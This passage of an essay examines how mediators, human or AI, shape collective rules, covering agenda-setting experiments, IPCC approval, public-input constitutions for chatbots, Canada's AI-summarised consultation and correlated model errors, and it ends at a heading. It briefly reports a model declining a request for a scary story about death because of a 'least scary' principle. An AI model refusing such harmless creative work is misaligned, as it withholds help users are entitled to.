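The club's members were meeting to decide how many aircraft to own and which types. Plott and Levine, both members, helped plan the agenda. They arranged the questions so that the club would probably choose the fleet they wanted, and it did.

One meeting can't show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so the researchers also ran committees in a laboratory. They paid each member an amount that depended on which option won, so they knew everyone's preferences. Committees with the same preferences reached different decisions under different agendas, and usually chose the option the researchers had planned for them to choose. Plott and Levine concluded that the agenda alone can control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

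A committee of nine deciding the rule on campaign essays shows how this works. The preferences are invented.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Write | Write with a note | Refuse |
| 3 | Refuse | Write with a note | Write |
| 2 | Write with a note | Refuse | Write |

"Write with a note" would beat "Write" by five votes to four and "Refuse" by six to three. If the chair first asks whether the model should help with campaign essays at all, six members say yes, and "Write with a note" then beats "Write" by five to four.

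Now suppose the chair first asks whether the model should add a note to such essays. Seven members' first choice doesn't include a note, so they vote no. That leaves "Write" against "Refuse", and "Refuse" wins by five to four. With the same preferences as before, the members have now chosen refusal, although six of the nine would rather the model wrote the essay with a note.

The second result depends on members voting for whichever side includes their favourite. The four supporters of "Write" could avoid the refusal, their least preferred outcome, by voting for the note in the first round. Theorists long argued that such strategic voting takes away much of an agenda setter's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that they had assumed one special type of agenda, and that under other types common in legislatures the agenda keeps more of its influence even if everyone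 votes strategically.

Strategic voting also requires members to know the next question and how the others will vote. Participants in a public consultation usually know neither. A model that groups the options for them would have the same power as Plott and Levine, even if nobody asked it to steer the outcome.

### Line-by-line approval by rival governments

Making rivals agree on every sentence is one protection against a biased drafter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, does this with its Summary for Policymakers. Scientists draft the summary of a much longer report, and government delegates then go through it line by line. They work by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence. The scientists also attend and can reject a change that contradicts the full report.

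In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on how to limit climate change. The scientists' draft included graphs of emissions from countries grouped by income. John Broome, a philosopher who helped write the report, wrote afterwards that a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted on deleting them. Saudi Arabia had a clear reason to object, because the graphs classed it as a high-income country while it counted as a developing country in the negotiations then under way for what became the Paris Agreement.

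The section on international cooperation lost even more. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the underlying chapter, complained in an open letter that delegates had cut almost 75% of the draft text. They removed some sentences because only one or two countries disliked them. The approved version states that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, offers lessons about participation and environmental effectiveness, but it omits the lessons themselves.

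This procedure makes it very hard for any one country to slant the text, because its rivals will notice. Anyone can also see what is missing, because the deleted graphs are still in the full report and its technical summary. A reporting service called Earth Negotiations Bulletin follows the sessions and describes who objected to what.

The members' opposing biases tend to remove content from the text rather than average out. When Saudi Arabia and a country with the opposite interest disagree about a graph, they don't settle on a version halfway between their positions, because each can delete material but neither can easily add it. The delegates also share a bias, because they all represent governments. Only the scientists are natural defenders of a sentence that embarrasses governments in general.

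Suppose a company gave campaigners, their opponents and its own lawyers each a veto over its model's rule on campaign essays. They might all accept "The model should handle political requests responsibly." Whoever trained the model would then decide what "responsibly" means for campaign essays.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two answers is better. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals, and could add their own.

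Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describe the choices staff made along the way in unusual detail:

| Step | What staff chose | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | American adults who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it | 1,002 participants |
| Examples | "Seed" statements to start the voting | 21 statements, 7 of them based on Anthropic's own constitution |
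| Moderation | Which statements were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible | 1,127 statements cut to 275 |
| Cut-off | As many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained | 95 ideas kept |
| Merging | Which similar statements to combine, and how | 75 principles |
| Rewording | How to turn "The AI should..." into "Choose the response that..." | Nearly all 75 principles |

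Moderation removed the most text, and the Collective Intelligence Project did it alone. Much of the removed text was repetition or gibberish, but some removals were judgment calls. For example, staff dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution can't give a model a way to report it. A participant might reply that the company could build one.

The cut-off used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the score multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

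score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Keeping 95 ideas meant accepting statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 100% support in group A and 70% in group B scores 0.70 and misses that cutoff. Group B contained about a third of the participants, so roughly a tenth of all participants could block a statement by disagreeing or passing. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements met the cutoff.

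Huang and colleagues say that no "true" threshold existed, and that they chose 95 to make the public's constitution comparable with Anthropic's. They also feared that training might fail if the two differed too much in length. These reasons are sensible for an experiment but unrelated to what the participants wanted. If Anthropic's staff had written a shorter constitution, the public's would have been shorter too.

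The score protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it has the same weakness as the IPCC's procedure. Voters were split on two statements, one that an AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Staff dropped both, so the constitution doesn't address the conflict. It does tell the model to choose the response that is "most worthwhile", and elsewhere the one that is "most acceptable", which hardly anyone could vote against. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

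### Did the examples and the rewording matter?

At least nine of the 75 principles contain the substance of a seed statement in nearly the same words, including the ones on torture, threatening behaviour and universal equality. Five of those nine came from seeds that staff had based on Anthropic's constitution. This overlap gives some reason to doubt both organisations' view that the seed statements probably made little difference because only the earliest voters were likely to see them before the public's own proposals.

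Anthropic reports that the public's constitution and its own overlapped by roughly 50%, but some of that overlap comes from statements Anthropic supplied. The participants did vote for these statements, and they would surely have proposed something about racism or harm on their own.

The rewording may have changed what the rules do. "AI should be respectful" sets a minimum that many answers could meet, whereas "Choose the response that is most respectful" always favors the more respectful answer, even if it is worse in other ways. Another principle tells the model to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked the resulting model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. People who don't want a chatbot to frighten them may still be happy for it to write a ghost story on request. The researchers picked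 this example because the two models differed, so it can't show how common such effects are.

Staff merged similar statements from participants, condensing at least ten about objectivity and bias into four. This stopped an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it, but it also discarded evidence of what people cared about. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

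Nobody knows how different the constitution would have been with other drafters. Two or three people independently split and merged the statements and then settled their differences, which guards against one person's quirks but not against assumptions the whole team shared. To measure the mediator effect, a second team would have to draft a constitution from the same 1,127 statements and votes.

Anthropic made the biggest decision afterwards, when it trained a research model on the public's constitution and kept the employee-written one for Claude. In 2024 it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

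### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

OpenAI's 2025 exercise left even more of the wording to staff, because the participants proposed no rules. They never read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts and produced the answers.

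To find out where the public disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI had a model rank the answers participants had ranked, using the Spec as its guide. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

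The ranker strongly influenced which changes staff considered, because they looked for changes where its rankings differed most from the public's. OpenAI warns that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. If it interpreted vague passages the way people tend to like, it would have hidden real disagreements between the public and the document.

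OpenAI then drafted changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new text and kept the proposals that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. This is close to the comparison between human and AI drafters that other studies lack, but OpenAI reports only a qualitative result. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the researcher's method would not scale to a much larger public.

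OpenAI reviewed both sets of proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's digest of the exercise, describes three of the outcomes. The Spec already allowed persuasive political content as long as it didn't exploit the traits of a particular person or group. The adopted change clarified that this means content for a broad audience, whatever the politician, party or topic. Many participants also wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI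 deferred until it had better safeguards.

In these three cases, public input clarified a policy the company already had, but did not immediately change what the model would do in the two areas where people wanted something new. The refusals may still be right, because participants judged one answer at a time and couldn't see from a single tailored message what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. But the example shows how much the reviewers decided. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists public input as one influence on the Spec, alongside what the company learns from deploying its models.

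The reviewers also work for a company with a stake in what the rules say. A rule on erotica or political persuasion affects the company's revenue, its legal risk and how regulators see it. Staff may set these interests aside, and some of the interests match the public's, since a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to prevent harm. Even so, staff who draft rules for their own company's product resemble the delegates in Berlin, who were approving text about their own governments, except that no rival takes part in the drafting. Replacing the staff with a model would not remove the conflict of interest if the same company trained the model and wrote its prompt.

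### Canada's 32 expert reports and one summary

Canada's government has made the most ambitious use of AI models to write up a consultation about AI policy. In October 2025 it gave the public 30 days to comment on a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to the official summary by the innovation ministry (ISED), *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

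The ministry used four language models (Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash) to sort this material into themes. People checked the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90% of responses in the right category. The models also did some of the drafting, as ISED says parts of their output went into the summary "paraphrased or taken directly", but it doesn't identify which.

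In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the summary with the 32 expert reports. He found that officials had softened blunt advice into balanced language that hid disagreements. For example, nearly all the experts thought public trust was essential, but they disagreed about regulation. Some wanted the government to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and cover technologies that Canada doesn't control.

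The summary supports Geist on this point. Its passage on the experts' views about safety describes "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and streamlined regulation, and mentions nobody who feared that regulation would go too far. But the pages on the public's comments do describe a split between optimists and sceptics.

Some of Geist's other criticisms go too far. He argues that the summary leaves out the experts' complaints about slow government procurement. It does lack their urgency, but it keeps some of the substance by mentioning outdated IT systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours".

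Others noticed the same smoothing. Jaxson Khan, a former adviser to the ministry, read some of the expert reports and found that they mostly agreed about Canada's problems but not about the solutions. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* quotes him on two disagreements, whether to back a few winning companies or a broad range, and whether to move fast or take time to build trust. BetaKit also points out that the summary gives no numbers. The ministry reports that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but readers can't tell whether 500 people said so or 5,000.

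Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, makes a slightly different complaint in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*. The summary does include conflicting recommendations, Attard-Frost writes, with strong safeguards in one place and rapid adoption in another, but it doesn't indicate how many people held each view or how the government would choose between them.

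### Was it the models or the officials?

The models could have caused the smoothing. The tests in the previous section found that language models tend to under-represent minority views, and summarizing 32 long reports gives them many opportunities to do so.

Officials had both the opportunity and a motive to shape the summary. BetaKit observes that the takeaways echo much of what the AI minister and the prime minister had argued for before the consultation. Teresa Scassa, a law professor and colleague of Geist's, found that the summary's conclusion differs from its main text. Many respondents in the main text demand strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties for companies that break the rules, but the conclusion describes a "general consensus" on transparency and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa calls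 this consensus rather convenient because it fits where the government was probably heading anyway. The conclusion does still include a call for strict liability laws, under the heading of security.

That shift happened after the models had read the comments, since the demand for penalties was already in the main text. But this doesn't prove that an official made the change. A model could have written the conclusion from the earlier sections, or an official could have adapted a model's draft.

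The prompt is a third possibility, and it is hard to separate from the other two. The ministry says it used the models to "identify common themes". A model that follows such an instruction will report what the experts agreed on and leave out what they disputed. The model would have produced the output, but the official would have decided to leave out the disagreements, perhaps without thinking about it.

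The ministry published the expert reports and the public's responses, but not the prompts, the models' raw output or the successive drafts. Without these, outsiders cannot tell at which stage a disagreement disappeared. Running the same four models again would not settle this, because a different prompt could produce a very different summary.

Geist's comparison shows how much the prompt matters. He compared the official summary with his own reading and with the output of ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI service. He uploaded the 32 reports to both and asked for the major themes "and areas of disagreement". Tools asked to find disagreements will probably find some, and they may exaggerate them. If the ministry's models had been asked for common themes, the two summaries would have differed even if every model and official had done a perfect job. Khan's reading makes it unlikely that the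 AI tools invented the disagreements, but he looked at only some of the reports.

In the comparison, two AI tools listed disagreements when asked, which counts against the idea that a model will inevitably smooth them over. Scassa notes that people put a spin on consultation results all the time, and that this critique was possible only because the ministry disclosed its use of AI and immediately released the underlying documents. If the ministry also published the models' unedited output, readers could check whether the dispute over regulation was still in the text before an official revised it.

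## When does one model's shared bias do more harm than many people's separate biases?

Copies of one model all have the same bias, while different people's biases partly cancel out when many people divide the work. A model can therefore be less biased than a typical person and still give a worse result than a large team. How large the team must be to do better than the model depends mostly on how much bias its members share.

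### How many people does it take to beat one model?

Suppose a company holds discussion groups on the campaign-essay rule. Each group recommends a score from 0 (refuse) to 100 (write), and the company adopts the average. N facilitators each run an equal share of the groups. They share a bias of c points. Each also has an individual bias, which averages zero across the profession and has a standard deviation of σ points.

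The average recommendation then misses the participants' view by c plus the mean of the N individual biases. Statisticians usually square such errors, so that misses in opposite directions don't cancel and large misses count for more. The expected squared errors are:

N independent people: c² + σ²/N

One model with bias b: b²

Only σ²/N shrinks as N grows, and using the model in more groups doesn't reduce b. The formulas leave out noise, which averages out for both people and models when there are many groups.

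The table below uses σ = 6, b = 3 and two possible values of c. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured all three quantities for any real set of mediators.

| Number of people | People's squared error if c = 1 | People's squared error if c = 3 | One model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 45 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 16.2 | 9 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 9 |

If c is 1, the break-even point is σ²/(b² − c²) = 36/8, or 4.5 mediators. A single person does far worse than the model, four people nearly match it, and five or more do better.

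If c is 3, the facilitators never do better than the model, because the bias they share is as large as the model's. Adding more of them brings their squared error closer to 9 but never below it.

In São Tomé, for example, the leaders' large individual biases would have little effect on an average over all 41 of them, so a comparison with a model would depend on the bias the leaders shared.

### When each decision stands on its own

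People's separate biases offset one another only when their results are averaged. Suppose 200 school districts each consult parents about how freely an AI tutor may discuss religion, and each district adopts its own result. In one case, the same model facilitates in every district and always makes the rule 3 points too permissive. In the other, each district has a different human facilitator, with c = 1 in the same direction and σ = 6.

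In any one district the model is the better choice, with an expected squared error of 9 against 37 for a human facilitator, and adding more districts doesn't change that. But with the model, parents who want a stricter rule lose 3 points in all 200 districts. With human facilitators, assuming their biases follow a bell curve, those parents would lose more than 3 points in 37% of districts and gain in 43%. Their average loss would be about 1 point.

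Which of these is worse depends on whether the harm adds up across decisions. A family lives in one district, so it has reason to prefer the smaller error, but a religious minority spread across the country bears the combined errors from all districts. If a different facilitator handles each of M decisions, the expected square of the minority's average loss is c² + σ²/M, which is the earlier formula with decisions in place of facilitators. Human facilitators therefore again do better than the model for that minority once there are five or more decisions.

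Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

Three companies might each consult the public, receive the same 1,000 arguments, and lose 20% of them when summarizing. If the three summarizers make independent mistakes, about 8 arguments will be missing from all three summaries. If they are copies of one model with one prompt, all three could miss the same 200, which is 25 times as many. However, independent mistakes would leave 488 arguments missing from at least one summary, compared with 200 for the shared model. A shared model is therefore worse when an argument needs to reach at least one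 company, but no worse on average when it needs to reach all three.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested what makes systems fail the same people. They trained small models to predict facts such as employment and health insurance from US census records. Models trained on the same records usually shared more failures than models trained on separate samples of the same population. In a similar test on credit records, error rates were nearly identical either way, so testing each model alone wouldn't have revealed the difference. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that compares groups, like the one of Consult's accuracy for disabled and non-disabled people, could miss shared failures.

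Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In one test on photographs, models that started from the same pretrained model were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch were.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that in a model of hiring, a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Two firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate on their list, and each can use its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. If the second firm uses its own evaluator, it gets a separate judgment. Under two fairly mild conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose regardless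 of the other's choice, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both used their own evaluators.

This result applies only loosely to value-setting, because the firms compete for the same candidates, whereas two school districts can both adopt the same rule. But the incentive carries over. Each district would sensibly choose the mediator with the smaller error, and none would be responsible for the parents who lose in all of them.

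The loss in hiring may also be modest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a later result that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings get at least half of the best achievable total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of this kind.

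Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument that a shared algorithm must shut more people out. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up unemployed whether firms use one algorithm or many. But they concede that film awards are different, because every jury can honour the same actor. Consultations are like film awards. If one company's summarising tool leaves out an argument, nothing guarantees that another company's tool will include it, so their reasoning about jobs doesn't apply.

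Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that society learns less when decisions are uniform. In one of their simulations, people choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. When everyone sees the same record, an unlucky start can make them all avoid the better option permanently. When they split into groups with separate records, society is more likely to discover the better option. If one model drafted every company's rule on campaign essays and always recommended refusal, nobody would learn what happens when a chatbot writes them. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little deliberate experimentation, or some variety in what people want, can largely solve the problem.

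### One committee's text is just as uniform

In the calculation so far, people's separate biases offset one another, but often they can't. When a company's staff write the document that governs its AI model, that one text applies to millions of users, and no other text offsets the drafters' individual biases. N is therefore 1, and the first row of the table applies, with 37 for people and 9 for the model.

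A committee of nine doesn't raise N to nine, because people who discuss one draft influence one another, and the same employer usually chose them all. To reach nine, the members would have to write separate drafts and have someone combine them. The staff who merged the public's statements for Anthropic did part of this by working separately at first.

A particular committee might still do better than the model. If individual biases follow a bell curve, with c = 1 and σ = 6, a lone human drafter would be closer to the participants' view than the model about 38% of the time, but the company couldn't tell in advance whether it had one of those drafters.

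How uniform the results are depends on the process as well as on whether the mediator is a human or an AI. Forty human facilitators produce varied results that an organiser can average, but a human drafting committee produces only one. Human drafting still keeps some variety between companies, so a user who dislikes one chatbot's rules can try a rival's. Switching would make less difference if every company used the same model to draft its rules.

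People who do the same job may also share biases, because they had similar training or employers recruit similar people. Hedden and Raghavan point to hiring managers, who tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Bommasani and colleagues agree that human managers share social biases, but cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant could escape much of that bias by applying to other firms.

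*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared how two dermatologists and two models classified 656 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Both pairs tended to get the same cases right and the same cases wrong, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. But the models' shared failures depended on skin tone. For the darkest skin, the rate at which both models failed was 8.2 percentage points higher than it would have been if their errors were independent. For the lightest skin, it was slightly lower than independent errors would produce. The dermatologists' shared failures showed no significant difference by skin tone.

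The study included only two dermatologists, so it provides little evidence about the profession. It does show that measuring the amount of overlap can lead to the opposite conclusion from looking at who the overlap harms.

A small overlap between people's errors would be enough to change the result of the calculation. Researchers usually measure overlap by the correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. If the shared bias varies from question to question and has a typical size of c, the correlation is c²/(c² + σ²). With c = 1 and σ = 6, the correlation is only 0.03.

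Real people probably have more in common. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people who forecast events. If mediators fall in the same range and one person's squared error stays at 37, a group needs seven mediators to do better than the model at a correlation of 0.1 and 19 at 0.2. At 0.3, no number of mediators is enough. Nobody knows where facilitators or drafters would fall in this range.

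### Do several models restore diversity?

An organiser who worries about one model's tilt could use several, as Canada's ministry did when it sorted its AI consultation with four. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the models' errors, which is usually written ρ. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's error as the sum of a part common to all the models and a part of its own. The common part accounts for a share ρ of the variance, or average squared size, of the error. Averaging M models leaves the common part as it was and divides the rest by M:

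share of variance left = ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

With a correlation of 0.6 and four models, this gives 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, so averaging leaves 70% of the variance, compared with 25% if the models' errors were independent. Averaging a thousand models with the same correlation would still leave 60%. In the earlier example, four such models would have a squared error of 6.3 instead of 9, and it would take seven human mediators with c = 1, instead of five, to get a smaller error. If the four models were independent, it would take 29.

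A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for some leading models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of this, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula. But errors also overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

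The second pattern matters more for an organiser, who will want to use the most accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured correlations that do fit the formula. They had panels of models judge which of two answers to a prompt was better, on a general test and on a safety dataset.

| Panel | Correlation on general test | Equivalent number of independent models | Majority vote correct, general test | Majority vote correct, safety data |
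|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% | 68% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% | 67% |
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% | 69% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% | 71% |

On the safety data, the correlation between the GPT, Claude and Grok models was 0.60. The leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within the same company, so choosing models from different companies made little difference.

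Adding five small open models brought in independent errors, but the small models were often wrong, so the larger panel was slightly less accurate on the general test than the best three models alone. On the safety data, where even the best models were right only about 70% of the time, the larger panel did best. Its lead over the top three was about ten answers in 300, which could be due to chance. If the lead is real, diversity helps more on questions that no model handles well, which may include disputes over values.

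*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that a method for combining models' forecasts gave more weight to models whose errors were unusual. A model's accuracy had almost no relation to its weight.

Other recent tests suggest that a larger panel often adds little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, although at least one model answered correctly on 98% of them.

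*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates noise from bias, a distinction this comparison also needs. When small models estimated quantities, the random variation between repeated runs was independent and averaged away. But different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the method. In the main test, averaging 15 models left the bias about as large as before. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging would have cut it to about a quarter of its original size.

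In the forecasting study, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 cited for people. This suggests that people differ more than models do, but part of the gap may come from the method. A forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models, so their errors would correlate even if their forecasts were unrelated. Spiro also took the human range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions.

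In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. Together they provided as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the human figure was 4.0 to 5.8. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a bias common to most people would have counted as correct. The result is good evidence that people's answers scatter more than models' do, but it can't show that people have less shared bias.

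Models may have learned some of their shared bias from people. Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas and found that human forecasters, before ChatGPT appeared, had a similar pattern of errors to the models. This is weak evidence because it covers only five areas. If models did learn the bias from people, replacing a model with a team of people would sometimes reproduce it.

All these tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, unlike a public consultation. The closest evidence on mediation comes from the summaries of European Parliament debates. The five models all tilted towards left-of-centre parties, so averaging them would not have removed the tilt.

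For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between prepared chatbot answers. The answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or religious values or secular ones, and in whether they emphasized security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and the values they expressed matched only 41% of people's preferences.

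This comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the models wrote freely while people chose from a deliberately varied set of options. People might also have sounded more alike if they had written their own answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared free writing by both. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, and answers from different people 0.66. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that even answers with plainly different ideas score 0.70 to 0.72 if they respond to the same prompt. The scores therefore show that the models varied less than people did, but not that the models wrote nearly the same thing.

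Changing the prompt may do more for diversity than adding models. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". On average across the models they tested, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that put security first rose from 30% to 53%. For teaching models what different people want, answers from one model with this prompt worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models.

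The models could evidently express the missing values but rarely did unless prompted. A drafter like the Habermas Machine could use the same kind of prompt to make sure a minority's position appears among its candidate statements.

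## Is a model's bias easier to detect, repeat and correct than a person's?

Someone has to notice that a view is missing before a better prompt can restore it. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) argues that bias is easier to find and remove in a program than in a person. He compares two studies of racial bias that he co-wrote.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented CVs, half of which had distinctively black names. They spent months faxing applications and setting up voicemail before they had any results. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers, but this average couldn't show which firms discriminated.

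The second study examined a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The researchers only had to run patient records through it and compare the results. The program rated black patients as less sick than equally sick white patients because it used health spending to measure sickness, and American society spends less on black patients. Correcting this would more than double the number of black patients who received extra help. The researchers and the manufacturer each built a corrected prototype.

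In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) apply the same reasoning to the law. Anyone with access to a program can change one feature of an application and run it again, even though reading the code doesn't reveal what the program will decide. Asking a manager what would have happened if the applicant had been a man is less useful, because people lie and often don't know their own reasons. The argument depends on developers keeping the training data and other components and letting others examine them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

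Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) reported plenty of resistance to Mullainathan's argument, in a debate where one camp would keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. Bias is also harder to measure in an AI mediator than in the health program. Researchers could compare the program's scores with how sick patients were, but nobody has the correct summary of a consultation to compare with the mediator's. A swap test avoids this problem by comparing how a model treats the two sides.

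### How to run a swap test

Suppose a model has to summarise 100 comments on the campaign-essay rule, 70 from people who want the model to write the essay and 30 from people who want it to refuse. The tester first saves the comments, the prompt and the model version so that they stay the same.

Next, the tester swaps the majority and the minority by replacing each comment with one that takes the opposite side but has the same length, tone and quality of argument, so that 30 comments now favour writing and 70 favour refusing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which alters single facts in a document to check whether a summary covers them, similarly requires each replacement to change the claim rather than paraphrase it, keep the same type of content and remain plausible in context.

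If a model writes the mirrored comments, a person should check them, because the model may introduce its own bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compared the stance of human texts with that of versions written by language models. In one set of results on abortion, 17% of the texts against it were classified as in favour once a model had rewritten them, while only 2% changed the other way. The classification software may have caused some of these changes.

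The tester then shuffles the comments. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, in all six possible orders. Although Ma prompted the model to treat all sides fairly, the summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. The differences were small, at 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale with a usual maximum of 1, and order had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency. But if supporters' comments always came first, a tester could misread a preference for early comments as a political one. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of decisions in hiring, lending and triage in which the effects of order preferences and ties were similar in size to the demographic effects under study.

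Next, the tester rewords the prompt and the comments without changing their meaning, and repeats every version several times to measure noise. Someone who doesn't know which version each summary came from then scores the summaries, for instance by the share of space each side gets. If a model scores the summaries in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) found that GPT-4o often strongly favoured the summary it saw first, and GPT-5.4 did so less.

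The averages might look like this, with invented figures:

| Version | Comments for writing | Comments for refusing | Space for writing | Space for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 30 | 72% | 28% |
| Swapped | 30 | 70 | 20% | 80% |

A majority with 70% of the comments got 72% of the space when it wanted the essay written and 80% when it wanted a refusal, a gap of 8 points in favour of refusal. Its average was 76%, 6 points more than its share of the comments. The original version, in which the majority wanted the essay written, looks almost unbiased on its own because the bias towards the majority and the bias towards refusal mostly cancelled out.

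The 8-point gap is a fault under any rule that treats the two sides alike, but the extra 6 points for the majority are a fault only if each side should get space in proportion to its numbers.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) judges neutrality by how far people on each side approve of an answer. The paper points out that an answer with one short paragraph per side can still please one side less, perhaps because the model chose weaker arguments for that side. Rerunning the model won't reveal this, so the tester would also have to ask people from both sides whether they approve of the answer.

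### How many runs does it take?

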